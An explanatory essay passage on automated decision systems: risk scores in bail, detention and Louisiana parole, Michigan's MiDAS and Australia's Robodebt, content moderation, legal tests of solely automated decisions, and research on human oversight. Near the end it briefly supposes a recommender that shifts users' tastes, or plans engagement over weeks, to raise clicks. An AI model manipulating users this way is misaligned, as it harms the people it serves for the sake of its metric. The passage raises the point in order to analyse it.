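ICE's figures fit the second pattern very well, as do those from a study by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac that Hausman cites. Judges in that study overrode 57% of recommendations for diversion, a more lenient outcome, but only 27% of recommendations against it.

The judges in the mid-Atlantic city did the opposite. They overrode recommendations to detain far more often than recommendations to release, so neither fear of blame nor automation bias can be the main explanation there. The law directed them to release most defendants, and they probably resisted recommendations to detain because these went against their usual practice. ICE's officers worked for an agency that wanted more detention, and a recommendation to release was the unusual one for them. In both places, officials more readily accepted the recommendation that matched what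 their institution expected of them.

Kentucky is harder to fit into this account, because its judges had mostly been setting money bail and the new recommendation was to stop. But the recommendation came from the legislature, and that in itself changed what the institution expected. It might have had much less effect if it had come from a software company.

Paperwork rules can add to the pressure to follow a tool's recommendation. In a sample of 266 releases that went against the ICE tool's recommendation to detain, the inspector general found that officers and supervisors had not given sufficient reasons in 71%. Better records would help others check those decisions. But if officers have to justify each release in writing and don't have to justify following a recommendation to detain, detention becomes the easier choice. Requiring a short reason for every decision would remove this difference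 in paperwork.

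## Where does an algorithm's output take effect without a person's judgment?

Louisiana's parole board can't overrule the state's risk tool. Since August 1, 2024, it has been able to grant parole only to prisoners rated low-risk, and in practice that rating comes from a tool called TIGER. Prisoners rated moderate or high risk don't get a hearing. By contrast, an ICE officer who disagrees with that agency's risk tool can still order a release, with some paperwork.

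### How a rehabilitation tool came to block parole

TIGER stands for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. According to an investigation by ProPublica and Verite News, it grew out of a 2014 federal program to help states reduce their prison populations. Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, said the plan was to give the people with the highest risk the most help, such as addiction counseling, therapy and job training. The parole board began considering the scores in 2018.

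The 2024 law made a mistakenly high score much more harmful to a prisoner. The mistake can now add years to their time in prison, whereas under the original plan they might have had to take a class they didn't need. The threshold for a high score should normally go up when a mistake becomes that much more harmful, but the law sets no threshold. The current statute, Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, requires a "low-risk level designation" for parole, from a validated tool that the corrections secretary has approved. It doesn't name TIGER or define low risk. The secretary can therefore change who is eligible for parole by approving a different tool, much as ICE changed its detention policy by editing software.

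Most of the facts that TIGER uses are fixed before a prisoner arrives. ProPublica lists the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations, and reports that nothing prisoners do to rehabilitate themselves counts. But the parole committee's rules, reproduced by Justia, describe the assessment as a mix of static factors, which can't change, and dynamic factors, which can. Both accounts could be right, because the assessment also identifies which programs a prisoner needs, and the dynamic factors may matter mainly for that.

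About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, are rated moderate or high risk, though some would be ineligible for parole anyway. Seven national experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically bar so many prisoners from parole.

A TIGER score can keep someone in prison without anyone's agreement, but a low rating isn't enough to release them. The board must still vote unanimously for parole. The prisoner also needs three years without a major disciplinary offense, 100 hours of pre-release programming if the prison offers it, any necessary drug treatment, and a literacy, education or job skills program or a high school equivalency certificate.

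A low-risk rating already had some legal weight before 2024. Parole normally took a unanimous vote, but a majority was enough if the prisoner met a list of conditions (Justia, *2020 Louisiana Laws*, 2020). The marked-up text of *Senate Bill No. 5* (McMath, Fontenot and Johnson, 2024) shows that a low-risk rating was already one of those conditions. The panel could therefore still grant parole to a prisoner with a moderate rating if the vote was unanimous, which it can no longer do.

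### Two men with the same rating

In 2021, the parole board voted unanimously to release Alonzo Allen, who was serving a 40-year sentence for drug and gun offenses. He had twice had his parole revoked, and the tool had given him a moderate rating. At the hearing, his warden praised his work on his addiction and noted that he kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. A board member asked whether the tool might be wrong about him, and Allen said it was. Nearly four years later, he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

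Calvin Alexander had the same rating and a similar criminal history. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offenses. He had completed anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. An old parole violation, for drinking and staying out after curfew, counted heavily against him. Two months before his hearing in September 2024, prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible.

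Allen's success doesn't prove that his rating was wrong, since many people with a moderate rating will stay out of trouble. The two cases differ because Allen could answer the board member's question, while nobody asked Alexander anything.

### How much of the fall in paroles is due to the score?

The board freed 858 prisoners in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 and 185 in the two years after, according to a later analysis by ProPublica and Verite News. The number of hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in parole fell from 48% to 26%.

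The number of paroles fell by 673. Paroles equal hearings times the grant rate, so we can estimate how much each contributed to the drop. If only the number of hearings had changed, the board would have freed about 343 people, or 515 fewer than before. If only the grant rate had changed, it would have freed about 462, or 396 fewer. The fall in hearings therefore explains between about 280 and 515 of the lost paroles, or 41% to 77%, depending on which change we count first.

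The score probably had little to do with the lower grant rate. If anything, excluding riskier prisoners should have raised the rate, because a board would be most willing to release those who still get hearings. The new voting rule is a more likely cause. If each of three members independently voted for parole 60% of the time, at least two would agree to parole in 65% of cases, but all three would agree in only 22%. Real members hear the same evidence and often agree, so the actual effect would be smaller. The board's membership also changed. Landry has appointed five of the seven members, and two of his appointees vote for parole in only about 21% of their cases. The chair, first appointed by Landry's Democratic predecessor, does so nearly twice as often.

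The score is only one reason for the fall in hearings. Prisoners now need a clean disciplinary record for three years instead of one. The pool of eligible people had also been shrinking since 2020, after a 2017 law that expanded eligibility caused a temporary surge. And the new conditions were not yet in force for the first seven months of Landry's term.

The most direct evidence of the score's effect is that the board canceled at least 70 hearings between August 1 and December 13, 2024, because of prisoners' risk scores. At the old grant rate, those hearings would have led to about 34 paroles. This count leaves out prisoners who never got a hearing date because of their rating, and they could easily outnumber those whose hearings were canceled. A better estimate would compare prisoners on either side of the low-risk cutoff, as Albright did for bail in Kentucky.

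The score will affect fewer people over time, because another 2024 law abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after August 1 of that year. *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) cites a forecast that the rollback of parole will double the state's prison population by 2034. That forecast doesn't measure TIGER's effect, since a low score can't help prisoners who are ineligible for parole.

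### The legislature's reasons

Patrick McMath, the state senator who sponsored the bill, told a committee that hopeless applications were delaying the most deserving ones and that he wanted the system to run more efficiently. But the board heard 40% fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. That makes a backlog less likely, though it doesn't rule one out, since a backlog also depends on how many people apply. If delay was the problem, the legislature could have used the scores to decide whose case the board heard first. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) records that the Senate passed the bill by 28 votes to 11, with every Republican in favor and every Democrat against.

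Landry argued that released prisoners keep committing crimes, but people released on parole returned to prison less often than those who served their full sentences (22.2% compared with 40.3% over five years). The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives similar figures and credits careful, individual review. The lower return rate is some evidence that the old board was good at choosing whom to release, although supervision after release may also have helped. It would be more useful to know how many people with moderate risk ratings returned to prison after the old board paroled them. If they did about as well as low-risk parolees, the new rule is keeping people in prison for little benefit to public safety.

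The same annual report describes an initiative, begun in fiscal year 2025, for people whose risk score makes them ineligible for parole. The board's individual review of these people no longer includes a decision about release.

### Can a prisoner challenge the rule?

Several legal scholars told ProPublica that Louisiana's law might violate the US Constitution's ban on increasing a punishment after the crime. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence, and that basing parole on a score prisoners cannot improve takes that chance away. In *Garner v. Jones* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that a new parole rule can violate the ban if it creates a significant risk of longer imprisonment. No court appears to have decided whether Louisiana's law violates it.

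An ordinary appeal is unlikely to help Alexander. In a case about a rescinded parole, available on FindLaw, the Louisiana Supreme Court repeated that the parole committee's decisions "generally cannot be appealed". A prisoner without a hearing has no decision to appeal. Alexander would have to challenge the rating or the law.

### Michigan's new prison classification

On December 1, 2026, Michigan began testing a tool in selected men's prisons that helps determine a prisoner's security level, which affects how freely they can move around and what classes they can take. Recidiviz, a nonprofit that makes software for corrections agencies, helped develop it. Knutsson (2026) reports in *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?* that the tool follows fixed rules and, according to Recidiviz, doesn't use AI to classify prisoners. Some headlines nonetheless called it AI.

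The state's announcement, carried in WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, says the new prisoner classification system should predict future violence about 30% more accurately, but Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) describes the goal as a 30% lower risk of violence. Better predictions prevent violence only if staff use them to place people differently and the new placements work.

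The 30% is hard to interpret even as a measure of prediction, because the announcement doesn't explain how the department calculated it. If the old system flags 40 of every 100 prisoners who go on to commit violence, a 30% improvement could mean that the new one flags 52. It could also mean that the AUC, which measures how well a tool ranks people, rises from 0.60 to 0.63, a change that would be hard to notice in a prison. Chance is 0.50, so the margin above chance would grow by 30%, from 0.10 to 0.13.

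Unless the pilot has changed the state's rule on setting prisoners' security levels, the Michigan tool's output is advisory. The announcement doesn't explain whether staff can override the tool, as Cartwright (2026) points out in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*. But under *Mich. Admin. Code R. 791.4401*, as it stood in January 2025, a committee that the warden appoints sets nearly all security levels. The committee must choose the least restrictive level that meets the prison's safety needs, and a prisoner who objects to a reclassification can file a grievance. Recidiviz's *Dynamic Classification*, a general page about its software, also describes staff overriding the result and recording their reasons.

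The committee's review could still become a formality. The new system updates its information continuously rather than at scheduled reviews, so it may suggest many more changes than the committee has time to examine. Recidiviz's software tracks overrides, which would let the department check whether the committee ever disagrees with the system.

More frequent updates could also help prisoners. Hakim Crampton, of Citizens for Prison Reform, told Daily Press about a man who did not get parole because the prison still classified him as a gang member. A new evaluation found that he had left the gang years earlier, and he was later released. Under Louisiana's rule, a change like his might have made no difference, because TIGER relies heavily on the distant past.

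### Fraud findings in Michigan's unemployment system

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began leaving decisions to software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). MiDAS compared what people had reported when claiming benefits with their employers' records. If the two didn't match, it sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If no answer arrived within ten days, it could record a finding of fraud.

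The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits. Someone accused of wrongly claiming $1,000 could owe $5,000 in repayment and penalties, before interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Some mismatches arose because the system spread a person's earnings evenly over a period, so that weeks without work appeared to be weeks with undeclared income.

The state later reviewed the findings from the system's first two years. According to Robert Charette's 2018 article on MiDAS in *IEEE Spectrum*, 85% of the 40,195 findings made entirely by the software were wrong. The most often quoted figure, 93%, comes from an earlier and smaller review. Staff had some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong. The cases may have differed in other ways, so we can't credit the staff with the whole difference. But the 44% error rate shows that involving a person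 gives little protection if that person mostly accepts the software's findings.

About 44,000 fraud findings were wrong. Michigan stopped making fraud findings automatically in 2015, and a federal lawsuit led to a full review and about $21 million in refunds by 2017. The refunds didn't compensate people who had lost homes or gone bankrupt in the meantime. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could sue the state for damages. That October, nine years after MiDAS began, the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

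The state's health department has since introduced an AI tool for checking food assistance cases. Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) quotes an expert who considers the earlier system a reason for caution. The department says the new tool helps employees who review cases line by line, which would make it advisory.

### Robodebt in Australia

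Robodebt, an Australian program to recover welfare overpayments, used even simpler arithmetic. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each two-week period. The tax office had only yearly figures, so the program divided them by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported.

This works only for people whose income never changes. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 every two weeks for half the year, then loses the job and receives A$500 in benefits every two weeks for the other half. Their yearly income is A$26,000, which averages out to A$1,000 per period. Suppose also that benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. The program would calculate that the person should have received only A$50 per period while out of work. Over 13 periods, the overpayment would be

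13 × (A$500 − A$50) = A$5,850.

In reality, this person reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated such mismatches, for example by asking employers for payslips. The automated program, which expanded nationwide in 2016, left that work to the people accused. If they didn't respond or couldn't find payslips from years earlier, the program based a debt on the average.

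The government raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against roughly 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement in 2021. It had collected about A$751 million of this. An error rate is harder to give than for MiDAS. Some people probably had been overpaid, but an average could not prove it, so every debt based on averaging alone was legally unfounded.

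Officials received internal legal advice questioning the method in 2014, and in 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals found it unlawful. The government didn't challenge those tribunal decisions in court, where a ruling would have been public and would have affected everyone else. Instead, it canceled the individual debts and kept the program running. It stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court, and began paying refunds in 2020. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, condemned the program in 2023 as "neither fair nor legal", and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

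### Posts removed by software

Large platforms remove far more posts than people could review. Some software looks for copies of known images, such as those of child abuse, by comparing digital fingerprints. Other software estimates the probability that a new post breaks a rule. Platforms can set two thresholds for that estimate. The system then removes posts above the higher threshold, sends those between the two to a human reviewer, and leaves the rest up.

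Even a very strict threshold for automatic removal produces many mistakes when a platform removes millions of posts. For example, if it removes 10 million posts a month and 97% of them break its rules, the other 300,000 are removed by mistake.

Since September 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required platforms to report each removal or restriction to a public database. Each record shows separately whether software found the post and whether software made the decision, so posts that software found but a person chose to remove can be identified. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci counted 353 million records from the eight largest social media platforms in the first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day. That total includes milder measures, such as showing a post to fewer people, as well as removals. They also found many inconsistencies in how companies filled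 in the records, especially at X.

The database doesn't record whether the decisions were correct. YouTube's own reports give a better idea of that, because the pandemic created something like an experiment. In March 2020, YouTube sent many reviewers home and let its software remove more videos without human review.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
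| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos restored after an appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

Successful appeals on YouTube quadrupled while removals less than doubled, which suggests that mistakes became much more common. The true error rate is still very uncertain, because users appealed only about 3% of removals in the second period, and people are more likely to appeal if they think they did nothing wrong. YouTube had accepted more mistakes in order to remove harmful videos quickly, and it brought back more human review later that year.

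### Can an appeal replace a decision?

In all these cases except Michigan's prison pilot, human judgment comes after the output takes effect, if it comes at all.

| System | Who chose the rule | Who could stop it in a single case | How long correction took |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER and parole | The legislature | Nobody on the parole board | No correction after more than two years |
| MiDAS | The unemployment agency and its contractors | A reviewer or judge, after an appeal | Two years to stop, four for refunds, nine for a damages settlement |
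| Robodebt | Ministers and senior officials | Staff or a tribunal, after a complaint | Three years to stop, four for the first refunds, nine for the latest settlement |
| Removal of posts | The platform | The platform's reviewers, after a complaint | A platform can restore a post at once |

The decisions with the highest stakes took the longest to correct. One reason is that a platform can easily change its own decision, while the two governments had money to pay back and a policy to defend. None of the government systems needed advanced technology, and Robodebt's central step was dividing annual income by 26.

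Requiring an official's approval differs from allowing an appeal mainly in what happens when nobody acts. If an official has to approve a fraud finding, the accused person isn't charged when the official is too busy to review the case. If the finding takes effect automatically, the person stays in debt unless they find out about the problem, understand it, meet a deadline and persuade a reviewer.

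Mistakes can go uncorrected at each of these steps. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 automatic decisions, of which 100 are wrong. Eighty of the people wrongly affected find out in time, a quarter of those appeal, and reviewers side with three-quarters of those who appeal. That corrects 15 mistakes and leaves 85. If the agency counts only successful appeals as errors, it will calculate an error rate of 1.5% instead of 10%.

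Appeals also deal with one person at a time, so they can correct many results without changing the rule behind them, as Robodebt's tribunal cases did for years. To find out whether its rule works, an agency has to check a random sample of cases, including people who never complained. A small sample is enough to expose a very bad rule. At MiDAS's error rate, a sample of 20 automatic fraud findings would have contained about 17 mistakes, and someone could have found them in the system's first month.

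## When does the law treat a decision as made by a machine?

Many laws give people extra rights when software alone makes an important decision about them, such as the right to have a person reconsider it. An organization can avoid granting these rights by having an employee approve each decision first, so it matters how much review the law requires of that employee. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces such laws to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for any decision that involved assessing a person's behavior.

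### "Solely automated" decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers any "decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for a person or affects them "similarly significantly". One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Organizations can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

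A lender may not escape the rule just by having an employee sign each refusal. The leading case began when a lender in Germany turned down a woman, known in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score but kept the factors behind it and their weights secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also worried that otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal, because the credit agency, SCHUFA, could say it had made no decision, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

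The ruling treats the calculation of the score as the decision, rather than the bank's later response to it. Since no person takes part in that calculation, the bank employee's role matters only to whether the score has a significant effect. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the result therefore depends on a factual finding about how lenders use the score. If lenders often ignored it, the same formula might not count as making decisions.

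"Almost all cases" in effect describes how often banks agree with low scores. As with judges, a high agreement rate doesn't prove that the score changed any decisions, but the CJEU did not require proof that the banks would have decided differently without it.

A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with secrecy. According to Rijo, it requires companies to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. If they think this would reveal a trade secret, they must put that claim before a court or regulator rather than refuse to answer.

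Article 22 is easier to enforce when nobody reviews the decisions. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automatically suspending drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, cites a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says it will appeal, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

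The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the proposal would no longer treat automated decisions as forbidden with limited exceptions. A draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position in October 2026 but still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Article 22 therefore remains in force with its original wording in December 2026. (Police and criminal courts follow a separate EU directive with a similar rule.)

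### A sentencing score that was not "determinative"

Eric Loomis, the Wisconsin defendant who objected to the secrecy of COMPAS, could not rely on Article 22. He argued instead that using the score violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. He had pleaded guilty to charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report containing the scores included a warning against using them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The judge still mentioned them, among other factors, when ruling out probation.

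In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence and held that judges may consider a COMPAS score "if used properly". It accepted the trial judge's explanation that other, independent factors supported the sentence, so the score was "not determinative". It also required reports with COMPAS scores to carry warnings, including that the formula is secret and that the scores describe groups of offenders.

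Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* but thought the majority had blurred an important distinction. She wrote that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. It is hard to see how anyone could check which of the two a judge had done. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor quoted in ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, said that a high score will make a minimum sentence or probation much less likely, all else being equal, whatever the court's instructions.

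The Wisconsin test is about the score's influence, specifically whether the judge had enough reason for the sentence without it. In principle, this is closer to a measure of decision power than the SCHUFA test, which is about reliance on the score. But the evidence is the judge's own account. Risk scores also draw heavily on criminal history, so a judge who sees a high score will usually find an independent reason for a harsh sentence in the same file.

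Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020) argue in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons* that the court wronged Loomis even if he would have received exactly the same sentence without COMPAS. They say a person facing prison should be able to understand how others are evaluating him and use that understanding to make his case.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote Article 22 in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Since February 5, 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organizations can now make most significant decisions automatically, provided they tell people about them and let them comment, contest the decision and get a person to intervene. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

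The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organizations to consider how far a decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, advises that reviewers should understand the system, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. They must do this for every decision, not just in spot checks. Helping to design the system doesn't count as meaningful involvement either.

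The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers the regulator examined believed their hiring software only supported human decisions, but the evidence showed that they were often making solely automated ones. In its case study, software rates job candidates green, amber or red. A manager reads the green applications carefully but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated. Two candidates for the same job can therefore have different legal rights, depending on how carefully the manager read their applications.

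Other parts of the same Act use different tests. The police version covers only decisions with adverse effects. For the intelligence services, the rules don't apply if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". If a reviewer never used that opportunity, the decision would be exempt under this test but not under the general one. Ministers can also specify, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, so they could change how many decisions the law treats as automated.

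The guidance was still unfinished in November 2026, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described it as "forthcoming". It will feed into a formal code of practice. Arnold & Porter expects in *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026) that courts will have to take the code into account, which they don't have to do with ordinary guidance.

### California's "replace or substantially replace"

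California's privacy regulations apply to technology that uses personal information to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A business substantially replaces human decisionmaking if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

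An earlier, much broader draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by providing a key factor in it. The final version does not cover a score that a person weighs seriously, even if the score usually determines the outcome.

The regulations cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. They apply to businesses, so they don't cover judges or state agencies. Regulators approved them in September 2025, but the duties for automated decisions don't begin until January 1, 2027.

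### One official under four tests

Suppose a bank loan officer receives 1,000 applications a year, each with a score from an outside agency. Of these scores, 800 point to approval and 200 to refusal. The officer spends about a minute on each file and follows the score in 950 cases. That is 95%, the same rate at which Spanish police kept VioGén's risk levels.

This rate alone doesn't determine the outcome under SCHUFA. If all 50 overrides are loans to people with low scores, only 150 of the 200 low scores lead to refusal, and 75% is well short of "almost all cases". If all 50 are refusals of people with high scores, every low score leads to refusal, and calculating the score probably counts as an automated decision. The official's own review could also be too superficial, since EU regulators' guidelines, as Rijo notes, require more than "a token review".

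To apply Loomis to this example, suppose the official is a judge who agrees with 95% of risk scores. That would be acceptable in Wisconsin if the judge could give reasons for each sentence that were independent of the score. Neither the agreement rate nor the minute spent on each case would determine whether it was acceptable.

In the UK, the 50 overrides show that the official can change the outcome, but they don't make the other 950 decisions human. Refusals made after a quick glance at a low score are probably automated, because they closely resemble the case of the red candidates. The result would probably be similar in California, because a minute is little time to analyze a score together with the rest of a file.

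| Test | Key words | Result for the official | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | "Based solely on automated processing"; "draws strongly" | Depends mainly on how many low scores lead to refusal | In force |
| Wisconsin | "Not determinative" | Allowed with independent reasons | Decided in 2016 |
| UK | "No meaningful human involvement" | Refusals after a glance are probably automated | In force; guidance in draft |
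| California | "Replace" or "substantially replace" | Probably automated if the official doesn't analyze the file | Duties start in January 2027 |

These tests would all be hard to apply from outside the bank. A high agreement rate is a useful warning, and in 2019 the UK regulator advised flagging reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). But a careful official might agree with a very accurate score 95% of the time, the same rate as a careless one who overrides 5% of scores at random.

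### How a definition changes the count

Governments also need a definition to list the automated systems they use. California law requires an inventory of high-risk systems that "assist or replace" human discretion in decisions with significant effects. This definition is far broader than the state's test for businesses because it can cover a system that assists an official who reviews every case thoroughly.

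Even so, state agencies reported no such systems one year and six the next, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). Some of the six were systems that the state had failed to report the first time, so not all of the increase came from new automation. The inventory depends on agencies recognizing that their software meets the definition, and an agency that thinks of its software as an aid to staff may not report it.

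A count of automated decision tools is of little use without its definition. Suppose a state has ten scoring tools for jobs and benefits. One acts without human review, staff approve the output of three after a glance, and staff seriously review the output of the other six. An accurate inventory would list one tool if it covered only those that act alone, four if it also covered those without meaningful human involvement, and ten if it covered every tool that assists a decision.

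### Feeds and the option without profiling

A feed easily passes the "solely automated" part of the test, since nobody reviews the order of posts, but it usually fails the part about significant effects. For example, when a video service recommends programs based on what someone has watched, the ICO considers the decision solely automated but typically not significant. It takes a different view of a game that profiles children and manipulates them into playing longer.

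The EU's Digital Services Act regulates feeds without relying on either condition. It covers recommenders that are "fully or partially automated" and requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version that isn't based on profiling. That version can still use an algorithm, such as one that shows the newest or most popular posts.

The option also has less effect if it is hard to keep. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of a feed without profiling, because Facebook and Instagram returned them to the profiled feed when they reopened the apps. A user who has to choose again every day finds it harder to leave the profiled feed than one who chooses once, although both have the option the law requires.

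### Does required human review give people more power?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, reviews 41 policies on human oversight and concludes that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. The policies can then do harm, because a nominal reviewer makes a flawed system look safe and takes the blame when it fails.

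Rubel and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which an official distances themselves from a morally doubtful decision by attributing it to an algorithm. They call this laundering one's agency. When a decision involves both a score and a human reviewer, an agency can blame the reviewer while the reviewer blames the score.

Newer experiments mostly support Green's doubts about reviewers. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 people oversee AI recommendations about hiring or lending. The overseers were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues gave 528 people simulated AI recommendations about job candidates. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of different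 races at equal rates. When the recommendations favored one group, participants also favored that group in up to 90% of cases.

These were simulated decisions, and someone responsible for a real applicant might take more care. Some reviewers do well in practice, including the one in ten bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city who did better than the algorithm. Defenders of human review argue that it works when reviewers have enough time, information and authority, which is roughly what the ICO's draft guidance requires.

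These conditions may not be enough, because that city's weaker judges had the same authority and the same kind of reports as its better ones, and it is much harder for a law to give reviewers good judgment than to give them time and authority.

Serious review also takes time. The loan official spends about 17 hours a year on 1,000 one-minute reviews. At 20 minutes each, they would take 333 hours, or more than eight full working weeks. The ICO acknowledges that organizations buy these tools to reduce human labor. If serious review uses up most of the savings, an employer has a strong reason to keep the reviewer but shorten the review. EPIC, an American privacy group, warned that the UK's approach could let an organization escape the rules by having a person press a button. The current draft rejects that in principle, but a regulator would still have to find out how long the person spent on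 each review.

The EU's AI Act will require people with suitable competence, training and authority to oversee many high-risk systems. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that legislators have postponed the duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to show that people can oversee it effectively. The bank could test this by secretly adding 40 files with obviously wrong scores to the official's 1,000, and having a second employee intercept them before they affected anyone. An official who caught 36 of the 40 would have real power over the outcome, but one who caught only 4 would not, even with the authority to override every score.

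## Do these algorithms pursue goals of their own?

A reviewer who checks outputs one at a time can catch a wrong score. But if a feed gradually changed its users' tastes because people with the new tastes click more, each post might still look harmless. A feed's ability to do this depends more on its goal-directedness, the extent to which it selects posts for their effects, than on its decision power.

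### Four characteristics that increase agency

Chan and colleagues list two characteristics besides directness of impact and goal-directedness that increase a system's agency. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without a specified method, and long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time. A system with more of these four characteristics has more agency, especially when they are combined.

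To produce a literature review with a search engine, a person has to type the queries, choose the papers and write the text, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. A factory robot may run for months without an operator and still have no agency in this sense, because it works within narrow limits and affects only the product it is making.

Kentucky's points table has no underspecification, since its twelve questions and their points determine every score. X's ranking model has a good deal, because its designers didn't specify which facts about a user predict a reply. But it does little planning, since it evaluates each post separately. Reinforcement learning can add planning. In this kind of training, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts toward whatever earns more reward over time. A recommender trained this way to maximize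 engagement over a month could learn to show a post today because of how it will affect what the user does next week.

### Would the system act differently if its actions had other effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) sets out the test that the points table failed earlier, which is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit passes, because it would choose other prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock blocking a pipe fails, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

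In their main example, a mouse on ice can head left or right. It ends up where it was heading 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%,

compared with 30% if it heads left. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time. A mouse that has learned this will head left in order to end up on the right, which is good evidence that it moves for the sake of the cheese.

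The same kind of experiment can distinguish a goal from a means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so its position must have mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. For a recommender, clicks might be the goal, like the cheese, and users' opinions the means, like the mouse's position.

Whether a thermostat counts as an agent again depends on where the system's boundary lies, in this case on whether the system includes the process that created it. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the installed thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold, but engineers who knew about the change would have designed a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of most programs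 trained by reinforcement learning. A finished program can't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but training under the changed conditions would have produced a different program.

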